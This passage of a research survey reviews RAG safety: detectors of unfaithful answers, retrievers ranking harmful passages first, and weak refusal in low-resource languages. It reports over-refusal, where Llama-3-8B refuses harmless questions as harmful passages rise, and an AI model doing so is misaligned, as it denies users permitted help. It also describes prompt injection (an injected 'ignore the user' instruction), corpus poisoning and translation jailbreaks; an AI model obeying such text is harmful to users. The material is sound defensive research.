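The link with the question was weaker when the passage was less relevant, which suggests that the model registers relevance before it forms an answer. This might help explain why unrelated web pages didn't weaken refusal in Nawal and colleagues' tests. But Wang and colleagues used factual questions and models without chat training, so the connection is speculative.

They also looked for neurons that specialise in one source. For each neuron, they compared how often it was active with a document and without one, and scaled the two rates to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy:

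KAPE = −(p_int · log p_int + p_ext · log p_ext)

Here p_int is the share for memorised knowledge and p_ext is the share for the documents. A neuron with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.33, so a low score means that the neuron specialises in one source. The researchers took the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, kept those that were active often enough, and switched off one group at a time.

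When Llama-3-8B had a passage containing the right answer, it answered 56.0% of questions correctly. Switching off the document neurons lowered this to 43.3%, and switching off the memory neurons lowered it to 49.4%. When the passages were unreliable, switching off the document neurons raised accuracy from 16.8% to 18.1%, while switching off the memory neurons lowered it to 13.3%. The two groups therefore differ in the expected way, but their roles overlap, since both helped the model use a good passage.

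*ReDeEP* (2024) attributes unfaithful answers to later feed-forward layers adding too much memorised knowledge while the heads that copy from the retrieved documents use too little of them. The method scores both contributions to detect unfaithful answers, and a companion method tries to prevent them by reweighting the two. In *CoDA*, Shi, Xie and colleagues likewise found that the processing of faithful and unfaithful words diverges in the middle to late layers, as attention to the documents weakens. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) found that the heads in Qwen2-1.5B that contributed most to using the context were mostly in the higher layers.

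Memory can cause errors, but the feed-forward layers may also use it to help the model check a document. When Wang and colleagues replaced the right answer in a passage with a false one, these layers contributed less to the document's answer, while the attention layers' contribution hardly changed. *FACTUM*, a study of citations that don't support the claims attached to them, disputes that relying too much on memory is enough to explain them.

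Researchers can make a model rely more on its documents. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), increasing attention to the context made a model give the document's answer to 92% of the questions it had previously answered from memory. But as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, this helps only when the documents are trustworthy. The same change could give a harmful document more influence.

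### How RAGLens detects unfaithful answers

RAGLens, a detector by Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of scores for heads and layers. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract features.** A language model processes the question, the documents and the finished answer. An SAE converts the activations at one layer into a list of features for each token of the answer.
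2. **Take the maximum.** For each feature, RAGLens keeps only its highest activation anywhere in the answer.
3. **Select features.** It ranks the features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is faithful. If half the answers are unfaithful, a feature active in all of those and in no others provides 1 bit. A feature equally common in both groups provides 0. RAGLens keeps the best 1,000.
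4. **Add up the evidence.** A classifier learns a separate curve for each selected feature and adds the results.

The second and fourth steps are:

z̄_k = max over tokens t of z_(t,k)

log-odds of unfaithful = β₀ + f₁(z̄₁) + f₂(z̄₂) + …

The maximum matters because a single invented date can make a long answer unfaithful. If a feature has an activation of 6 on one token and 0 on the other 99, its average is 0.06 but its maximum is 6. In the second formula, suppose β₀ is −1 and two features contribute 2.5 and −0.5. The log-odds are then 1, which is a 73% probability that the answer is unfaithful. Because the contributions are added together, one can see which features raised the score and which words activated them.

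Xiong and colleagues tested RAGLens on answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives the AUC for two test sets, RAGTruth and Dolly. SAPLMA is an earlier method that trains a probe on ordinary activations.

| Method | RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | Dolly, Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | Dolly, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.711 | 0.650 | 0.803 | 0.709 |
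| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.857 |

RAGLens beat ReDeEP in every column, although by only 0.015 on Dolly with the larger model.

Some of its features have quite specific meanings. One in Llama-3.1-8B activates just before numbers or dates that the documents don't support, such as "at the age of 34" when they contain no age. When the researchers set this feature to zero at that point, the model invented an age of 25. When they raised it to 20, the model wrote "an unspecified age". The feature therefore seems to be a warning signal that often fails to prevent the error, rather than the cause of it.

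A second feature activated on the date "January 1, 2021" in a summary of an article that didn't give the year. Its activation fell when Xiong and colleagues added 2021 to the article, but stayed high when they added 2023 instead. This is good evidence that the feature compares the answer with the document, though it comes from selected examples.

The warnings helped somewhat when the researchers told Llama-2-7B which words were suspect and asked it to revise its answers. In a sample of 45 answers, the share that human annotators judged unfaithful fell from 71% to 56%. GPT-4o judged all 450 answers and found a smaller drop, from 37.8% to 34.2%.

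### What transfers between models and datasets

The method worked on all seven open models that Xiong and colleagues tried, which have 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The features did not carry over between models, because an SAE is trained on one model's activations. Each new model therefore needs its own SAE, selection of features and classifier.

A detector can check text that another model wrote by having its own language model read the documents and the answer. *InterpDetect* does this with scores like ReDeEP's, which it computes from the small Qwen3-0.6B to judge answers written by GPT-4.1-mini. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that success at this doesn't show that features keep their meaning across models.

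RAGLens transferred unevenly to unfamiliar data. The table shows its AUC on Llama-2-7B when Xiong and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on each of three.

| Training data | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

RAGTruth covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data, while the other two sets each cover one kind of summary. Xiong and colleagues conclude that varied training data makes the detector more robust. Performance also depends on the kind of task. Within RAGTruth, a detector trained on summaries scored 0.825 on answers to questions, but one trained on descriptions of structured data scored only 0.539 on summaries.

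In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) tested RAGLens separately after refitting it to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. Its AUC for flagging whole answers was 0.88 to 0.90 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.84 to 0.89 on HalluRAG, a dataset that Xiong and colleagues hadn't used. It beat SAPLMA in five of the six comparisons. However, SAPLMA was better at locating the unfaithful words in HalluRAG with all three models. Furumai and colleagues had to adapt RAGLens for this task, and HalluRAG labels whole sentences, so the result is less informative about individual words.

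SAPLMA's good results raise the question of whether a detector needs an SAE. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the SAE features with raw activations, the detector did about as well with many of them but worse with only a few. The SAE therefore helps by providing a short list of features that people can interpret, rather than by adding information. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe trained on the same number of labels. They cite work in which better ordinary probes reduced the apparent advantage of SAE features.

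Detectors can also help train the model. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) built a detector into a language model and trained the two together, which substantially reduced unfaithful answers.

An answer can be faithful to the retrieved documents and still be harmful. An and colleagues observed models adding dangerous details from memory even when the retrieved documents were safe. RAGLens might flag those details, but it would probably not flag an answer that accurately repeats instructions from a harmful document. The tests of RAGLens measured faithfulness, not safety, so its value as a safety monitor is unknown.

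### Harmful passages and harmless questions

Retrieved documents often weaken a model's refusals of harmful questions, but they can also make it refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) studies this with RAGRefuse, a set of 2,970 prompts in six subject areas. Each prompt combines a harmful or harmless question with three, five or seven passages. In one example, a doctor's question about evaluating chest pain comes with two useful passages and one offering a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

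Llama-3-8B refused more harmless questions as the number of harmful passages rose. One harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled the refusal rate. The model refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law. Qwen1.5-7B rarely refused harmless questions. Maskey and colleagues attribute this to the model reasoning before it answers, but Qwen1.5-7B is an ordinary chat model, so the explanation is doubtful.

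An and colleagues had found that harmful documents made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions unsafely four times as often. Together, the two results suggest that harmful passages make this model worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones, rather than more or less cautious overall. The comparison is tentative because the questions and passages came from different sources.

Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and in some cases every passage was harmful, so the model may have had nothing suitable to answer with. An automatic judge sorted the responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. It had no category for responses stating that the passages didn't contain the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted those separately from safety refusals.

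### Steering away from over-refusal

Maskey and colleagues' remedy, SafeRAG-Steering, uses a difference in means, like the refusal direction. They compared harmless questions that the model answered when the passages were harmless with harmless questions that it refused when some passages were harmful:

v = mean(answered) − mean(refused)

Before averaging, they scaled each token's activations to length one. While the model generates an answer, they add the vector to one layer's activations at every token, multiplied by a strength α:

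h′ = h + α · v

This simple method is a sensible choice. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering Llama-3.1-8B to answer in a chosen language. Steering with a difference in means scored 84.5 out of 100 when it was based on ordinary activations and 42.3 when it was based on SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap.

With steering, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmless questions fell from 53.4% to 4.3%, and Qwen1.5-7B's fell from 4.7% to zero. The researchers chose the layer and strength using part of the test set, which makes these figures somewhat optimistic, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fall as large as Llama's. However, the judge counted any attempt to respond, however inaccurate, as a direct answer, so the figures don't show whether the new answers were useful or repeated harmful text from the passages.

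The more serious gap is that the paper's results give no refusal rate for harmful questions after steering, although the test set contained 232 of them. The paper's summary still states that steering preserves legitimate refusals. The tuning also rewarded only direct answers to harmless questions, so it would have favoured a setting that stopped the model from refusing anything.

There is good reason to expect such a side effect. In the toy case with two numbers, suppose answered questions average (1, 1) and refused ones average (3, 1). Then v is (−2, 0), and adding it moves any question at (3, 1), harmless or harmful, to the average of the answered ones. In Joad and colleagues' experiments, adding a refusal direction made models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, so subtracting a similar direction could plausibly make them refuse fewer of both.

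The vector may represent the absence of harmful text as well as refusal, because the answered and refused questions also had different passages. Comparing answered and refused questions with equally harmful passages would help to separate the two.

### The refusal direction with and without documents

No published study appears to have measured the refusal direction in the same model with and without retrieved documents. Nawal and colleagues came close, but they measured the probability of refusal words in the output rather than the model's activations. Gupta and colleagues measured the direction, but compared prompts with and without tools rather than retrieved documents.

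The closest internal measurement is in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, which compared full and compressed prompts in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B. At each layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict whether the model would refuse, and used its weights as the refusal direction. They measured activations along this direction at the last token of the prompt. For harmful prompts that the models normally refused, the values were clearly positive in every layer with the full text and negative with the compressed text. This shows that changing the form of the context can remove the refusal signal, but it doesn't show whether adding documents has the same effect.

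CORTEX already makes the kind of comparison that the question needs, though for faithfulness. Furumai and colleagues run a model on the same answer with and without the documents and subtract the activations for each token:

Δh = h(with documents) − h(without documents)

For refusal, one could apply the same subtraction at the end of a harmful question and check how much of Δh lies along the refusal direction. This would need a control that pairs the same documents with harmless questions, because a longer prompt may shift the activations whatever the request. One could also measure Zhao and colleagues' separate harmfulness direction to see whether the documents keep the model from representing the request as harmful or only keep that representation from leading to a refusal.

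## The retriever, and safety methods developed for retrieval systems

Refusal training applies to the model that writes the answer. In a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, a separate model, the retriever, chooses the documents before that model starts writing. A retriever outputs only a ranking, so it can't decline a request in words. The closest it can come to a refusal is to rank harmful passages too low to reach the prompt.

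### How a retriever scores a passage

A dense retriever is a neural network that converts a text into one list of numbers, called an embedding. It embeds every passage in the collection in advance, then embeds each query as it arrives and compares the two. As Park, Kim and Ko (2025) explain in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, the comparison is usually a dot product or a cosine similarity:

dot product = q · d

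cosine similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the embeddings of the query and the document, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. Suppose the query is (3, 4), passage A is (3, 4) and passage B is (8, 6). The dot products are 25 and 48, so B ranks first. The cosine similarities are 1 and 0.96, so A ranks first, because cosine similarity compares only direction.

The network learns its embeddings from pairs of queries and relevant passages. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ULME*, use a standard contrastive loss, which in one direction is:

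loss = −log [ exp(q · d⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(q · d / τ) ]

The relevant passage is d⁺, the sum covers all passages in the training batch, and τ is a constant, here 0.05. If the relevant passage scores 0.8 and the only other passage scores 0.7, the fraction is 0.88. Training pushes the fraction towards 1 by raising the relevant passage's score and lowering the other's.

This formula doesn't include what a reader might do with the passage. If someone asks how to build a bomb, a passage with working instructions is relevant, and a retriever that ranks it first is doing what it was trained to do.

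### Six retrievers and 520 harmful requests

BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) measured the consequences in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*. They had Mistral-7B write a passage answering each of 520 harmful requests, mixed these passages with English Wikipedia, and checked whether six retrievers ranked the right passage first. For comparison, they used harmless questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set. The table gives percentages of queries.

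| Retriever | Right harmful passage ranked first | Right harmful passage in top five | Any harmful passage ranked first | Harmless question: right passage ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16.0 | 34.4 | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| Contriever | 50.2 | 71.9 | 90.8 | 40.6 |
| LLM2Vec | 61.4 | 81.9 | 99.0 | 50.9 |
| NV-Embed | 59.0 | 78.5 | 97.5 | 59.6 |
| Promptriever | 49.2 | 78.1 | 99.4 | 50.2 |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.7 | 78.5 | 93.9 | 62.7 |

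Four of the six retrievers ranked the right harmful passage first for more than half of the requests. The last four in the table are built on language models. The language models behind LLM2Vec and Promptriever had been through safety training, but this made no visible difference.

According to BehnamGhader and colleagues, retrievers that did better on harmless questions generally did better on harmful ones too. Retrieval skill doesn't fully explain how they did on harmful questions, though, since DPR beat Contriever on the harmless questions but found far fewer of the harmful passages.

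Some retrievers also accept detailed instructions about what to look for. For each of 50 requests, the researchers added ten passages describing different materials or methods and wrote a specific query for every passage. Promptriever ranked the matching passage 2.09 on average, on a scale from 0 (most similar) to 100 (least similar).

They then gave passages chosen by NV-Embed to three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All three gave more harmful answers than they did without the passages. With ten passages in the prompt, Llama Guard flagged 67.12% of Llama-3-8B's answers as harmful.

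These rates come from a collection that contains an answer written specifically for each request. The researchers acknowledge that retrievers may also favour text written by language models. When An and colleagues searched Wikipedia alone, about 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. How often a retriever returns harmful text therefore depends heavily on what the collection contains.

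### Giving a retriever the model's refusals

Safety training disappears when developers turn a chat model into a retriever. In *LLM2Vec-Gen*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because contrastive training moves texts into a new space that no longer matches the one in which the model represents its answers. Their method encodes what the model would reply to a query, whereas an ordinary retriever encodes what the query asks for.

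The language model first answered 160,000 ordinary queries, and its answers were embedded. Ten new tokens were then added to the end of each query and trained, along with two small networks, to predict the embedding of the answer. The language model was left unchanged. Because the model would probably refuse a harmful query, the query's embedding should be closer to that of a refusal than to that of harmful instructions.

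Liu and colleagues' ULME trains one model for both retrieval and answering. It also pulls part of the query's representation towards a summary of the answer. The table shows the percentage of the same 520 requests for which the right harmful passage was among the top five results. The collection had 1,796 passages, far fewer than in the 2025 test, so the two tests' rates aren't comparable.

| Language model | LLM2Vec | LLM2Vec-Gen | ULME |
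|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.8 | 42.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 45.0 | 43.2 |

Both methods reduced harmful retrieval at every model size, but neither came close to eliminating it, and larger models still retrieved harmful passages more often with either one. The measure counts only the passage written for each request, so a retriever that returned instructions for a different crime would look safer than it is.

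The effect may be limited partly because a refusal usually mentions what is being refused. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that the words most similar to the embedding of a request for a fraud tutorial included "illegal" and "laws", but also "fraud" and "committing". An embedding like this could still lie near a passage that explains how to commit fraud.

### Sparse autoencoders on embeddings

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) only needs activations to rewrite, so it can be applied to models that don't write text. In a retriever, it can take the finished embedding as input, which gives each passage one list of features instead of one per token.

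Park and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings that a retriever called SimLM produced for 8.8 million web passages and about 500,000 queries. The SAEs had 32 times as many features as an embedding has numbers, with 32 to 128 of them active for a typical text. They tested the SAEs in three ways:

- **Retrieval after reconstruction.** They replaced the embeddings with the SAE's reconstructions and searched again. The score was the average of 1/rank for the right passage, counting zero if it was outside the top ten. It fell from 0.411 to 0.371 with 128 active features and to 0.328 with 32.
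- **Finding the intruder.** GPT-4.1 mini saw nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and had to find the odd one out. It succeeded 85.9% of the time with 32 active features and 76.4% with 128, where guessing would give 10%.
- **Predicting the ranking.** People saw a query, two passages and descriptions of their active features, and had to say which passage SimLM ranked higher. They were right in 90 to 94% of cases.

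More active features therefore preserved the retriever's behaviour better but were harder to interpret. The ranking test is the most convincing of the three, because it included pairs in which SimLM had preferred a wrong passage to the right one. People correctly predicted SimLM's preference in 92.1% of these pairs, which they couldn't have done by choosing the better passage.

Changing features can also change which passages the retriever returns. In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) tested this with the question "What is the primary focus of a university education?" Strengthening a feature for employment raised the number of job-related passages in the top five from two to three, and strengthening one for learning raised the number of learning-related passages from three to five. They still describe the link between features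 and results as correlational.

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, provide stronger evidence. They removed the directions of features that a query and a passage shared from the passage's original embedding:

d′ = d − P(d − b)

P keeps only the part that lies along the chosen features, and b is a constant the SAE learned. Removing the shared features lowered the similarity score on all seven datasets. Some fall is expected, since removing what two embeddings have in common makes them less alike. Removing features active only in the passage raised the score overall. The experiment shows that the shared features account for part of the score, but not that their descriptions are correct.

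These explanations can help diagnose errors. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) examined a question about laboratory monitoring for newborns taking retinoids, a type of drug. The retriever ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. The acne passage had zero activation for infant health, but its higher scores on the features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance outweighed this.

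Their measurements also show how much the features vary in quality. Five medical experts used descriptions of features to judge whether each would be active on a passage. Collectively, they were right in 27 of 30 cases, but the features came from the 60 that had scored best in an automatic test. In that test, a language model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.44 on the medical collection used for training and at 0.23 to 0.33 on five others. On most unfamiliar collections, searching with the SAE features also worked less well than searching with the original embeddings.

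SAEs therefore work on retrievers once researchers refit them. These experiments used ordinary searches and did not look for a feature that represents harm, so the use of SAEs for safety is untested. Suppressing a feature for explosives would be easy, but it would also hide pages on mine clearance. It would be more useful to distinguish reading about a danger from learning to cause it, but contrastive training does little to make a retriever represent that difference.

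### Controlling the sources

If the retriever can't detect harm, developers can restrict what it searches by approving sources, removing dangerous documents or limiting who can search them. These controls also help against corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds misleading or harmful passages to a collection.

Reputable sources can contain harmful information. To build *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that Wikipedia articles answer. The full set contains 987 questions, including 304 about explosives and 135 about cyberattacks.

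Removing the article that contains the answer would prevent many harmful answers, since the tested models gave the requested information far less often when given other articles on the same topic. But someone would first have to find that article, and most people who read it have legitimate reasons.

Developers don't always choose the sources. Nawal and colleagues point out that users paste links into assistants and that browsing agents open pages the user has clicked on. A filter on the developer's own collection doesn't screen those pages.

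### Checking that the documents support the answer

A support check compares a finished answer with the retrieved documents. A typical check splits the answer into claims, looks for a passage that supports each one, and flags or removes any unsupported claims. For example, if the answer states that a bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million, but the documents support only the date, the check should accept the date and flag the cost.

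Detectors that read a model's activations, such as RAGLens, can also check whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text. Either kind of check can pass a faithful summary of bomb-making instructions, so it has to run alongside a harm check.

### Abstaining when the evidence is insufficient

Abstention means saying that the documents don't contain the answer. It differs from refusal because the model would answer if it had the evidence. A test of refusal therefore has to include documents that contain the answer.

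Adding documents that lack the information needed to answer a question can make models answer incorrectly more often. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. Gemma 27B answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without documents and 66.1% when the documents were insufficient. To decide when a model should abstain, they combined the model's own confidence with a judgment of whether the documents were sufficient. This raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10% among the questions that models still answered.

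Models can answer wrongly even when the answer is somewhere in the prompt. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested models on harmless questions. The models were right 82 to 92% of the time when they received the document with the answer, but only 20 to 33% of the time when they received a limited amount of useful evidence along with distracting documents.

### Treating documents as data

A language model receives its instructions and the retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. If a retrieved web page contains the sentence "ignore the user and recommend this product", the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

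One defence marks where the documents begin and end, and trains the model to follow instructions only outside those marks. *SecAlign* (2025) does this using examples in which a document contains an injected instruction. Training makes the model more likely to give an answer that does what the user asked, and less likely to give one that follows the injected instruction. On open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the success rate of various injections, including some more sophisticated than those used in training, to below 10%.

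This training addresses prompt injection, in which a retrieved document contains harmful instructions and the user is the victim. The loss of refusal after retrieval is a different problem. When a user asks for a dangerous recipe and the retriever supplies it, the document contains no instructions to the model. A model that treats the document only as data and follows only the user can still pass the recipe on.

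## How far refusal training reaches low-resource languages

Developers mainly use English examples to teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may not refuse the same request in a language it has seen little of. In 2023, researchers found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages made GPT-4 much less likely to refuse them. By 2026, the gap in refusals between English and these languages had nearly closed in at least one commercial model, but it was still wide in small open models.

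### Ten African languages in 2026

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models in English, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Its dataset has about 2,000 prompts per language, based on scenarios set in countries where people speak that language. In one Swahili scenario, fraudsters impersonate aid organisations to raise money for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A harmful prompt asks for a phishing email for the scam, and a harmless one asks how to register a charity in Goma.

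GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each answer handled the risk, which meant refusing or redirecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It rated language quality separately. The table gives average scores out of 100 for seven of the models.

| Model | Risk handling, African languages | Risk handling, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
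| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna handled risk almost as well in the African languages as in English, while the scores of Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B fell by more than half. A model also loses points for refusing a harmless request or giving an incoherent answer, so these scores are not refusal rates. The judge model is from the same family as Luna and might have favoured it, although people who reviewed samples of the judge's verdicts in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with 87 to 96% of them. Many of the harmful prompts were probably easy to recognise, since in four of the ten languages all three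 annotators agreed on whether each prompt was safe. Subtler requests might reveal a larger gap.

The system cards of more recent models give little information about low-resource languages. Anthropic combines its results for Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages into one figure, which could hide a much lower score in one of them. For example, if the prompts were divided evenly and 96% of the answers were harmless in six languages, the reported total of 94.67% would leave about 87% for the seventh. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safer answers and more resistance to jailbreaks than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't separate these results by language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the training data as multilingual "with strong English coverage", which is too general for comparing a language's safety with its share of the data.

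The gap doesn't always follow the amount of data. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe how government AI institutes tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages that included Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. On average, human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The rate in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the rate in English. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese and Korean as well as in Swahili. On privacy, the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in their best other language.

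### Harmless because the model didn't understand

A refusal rate is hard to interpret when a model barely understands the language. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, reports refusal rates of about 90% in English and between 35% and 55% in these languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) points out that LSR covers one model, detects refusals automatically and doesn't check whether the model understood the request.

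In their own study, they gave six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with Nigerian languages. Two native speakers per language scored about 120 answers from each model, separately recording whether the model refused, whether the answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. The table gives percentages of all the scored answers.

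| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 | 55 | 13 | 6 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 1 | 18 | 41 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 0 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| Aya 101 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 25 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 0 | 34 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 8 |

Anyanwu and colleagues define the safety gap between languages as:

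gap = harmful rate in the language − harmful rate in English

GPT-4o mini has a gap of 41 − 18 = 23 points in Yoruba. Aya 101, which Cohere trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, has a gap of 25 − 60 = −35 points. This negative gap is weak evidence that Aya is safer in Yoruba, because Aya understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests and some of its answers repeated stock phrases unrelated to the question. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes just repeated the request.

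Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only one of the six models with good evidence of safety in Yoruba, because it understood nearly all the requests and still gave few harmful answers. GPT-4o mini understood most of them and refused almost none. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers about as often as it understood the request, which suggests that it complied with most of the requests it understood. However, the annotators scored understanding and harm independently, so the harmful answers and the answers that showed understanding may not fully overlap.

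These results fit the prediction from mismatched generalization that a model is riskiest in languages it understands but has had little refusal training in. The results for Pidgin, which most of the models understood much better than Yoruba, also fit. Four of the six models gave harmful answers more often in Pidgin than in English. Llama 3.3 70B refused about as often in both languages (36% and 38%), but its harmful answers rose from 16% in English to 31% in Pidgin, an increase that refusal rates alone would not show.

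The comprehension scores are also flawed. Annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood 50% of the English requests and 72% of the Yoruba ones. It refused 47% of the English requests, so the annotators may have counted refusals as failures to understand.

### What affects transfer

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records. Several identify pretraining data as the main bottleneck. Safety training improves a model's behaviour much more in languages that were well represented in pretraining than in others.

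The amount of available text varies greatly between languages. Azime and colleagues list 2,400 MB of Swahili, 239 MB of Yoruba and 5 MB of Wolof in the web collection MADLAD. The number of speakers doesn't reliably predict the amount of text. Oromo has about 37 million speakers and 88 MB of text, while Zulu has about 27 million speakers and 257 MB.

Their test results also suggest that more training in a language can improve risk handling in that language but weaken it in English. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a version of Qwen3.5 4B that developers adapted to African languages, scored 50.6 for risk handling in those languages and 70.0 in English, while Qwen3.5 4B scored 36.0 and 78.0. The added African-language text may not be the only cause, because the two models may also differ in their instruction training. The lower English score is consistent with a study in the review which found that training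 a safe model on a new language can weaken its refusals even if all the new text is harmless. A team that adapts a model to its own language therefore needs to repeat the safety tests in English too.

A language's script and word structure also matter. Models tend to break words into many small tokens if a language has an uncommon script or builds long words from many parts. A word that is one token in English might be six in Amharic. Lemofouet and colleagues argue that this splitting weakens the model's representation of meaning and makes refusal less reliable.

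*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training also transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. None of these is a low-resource language, so the result doesn't show whether safety training in Swahili would help with Zulu, another Bantu language.

Some training methods need less safety data in each language. The review describes one that trains a model to represent a request similarly in several languages, and others that edit parts of the network that languages seem to share. Copying refusals from a stronger model can make a model easier to jailbreak. When researchers trained open multilingual models on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini, jailbreaks succeeded up to 16.6 percentage points more often, because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous examples reduced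 this increase. Lemofouet and colleagues note that few of these methods have been properly validated on African languages.

### English preference training and its limits

English safety training can transfer to many other languages without any examples in them. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The researchers used only English pairs, with the less toxic text preferred, and then measured the toxicity of the models' continuations of prompts in 17 languages. For the multilingual model mGPT, the probability of a toxic output fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Toxicity also fell in versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which had seen relatively little text in languages other than English.

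The reduction in mGPT was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. None of these is a low-resource language, so something besides the total amount of digital text must affect transfer. The training also made the models' output less varied and, by a standard measure of how predictable text is, less fluent.

Refusing is also a different task from avoiding toxic wording, because a model has to recognise harmful intent to refuse but can continue a sentence politely without recognising it. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* examined refusal and found that English-only training did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm.

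That study also measured whether a model replied in the language of the prompt, since a refusal in English may be useless to the person who asked. Llama 70B did best on the two measures combined after training on data in high-resource languages. Making Llama 8B reply in the user's language could reduce its safety. Translating and doing more of the processing in English helped smaller models and low-resource languages, but made little difference to Llama 70B.

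### Faulty translations and incoherent answers

Most multilingual safety tests begin as English prompts, and translation can change what they test. Vij and colleagues describe a Cantonese test whose annotators evaluated the answers under Canadian law, where some prompts were no longer harmful. One concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. An answer that helped someone copy the poem would have counted as a safety failure only if the annotators had kept the prompt's original label. Translated prompts can also keep English names, so the test mixes two languages.

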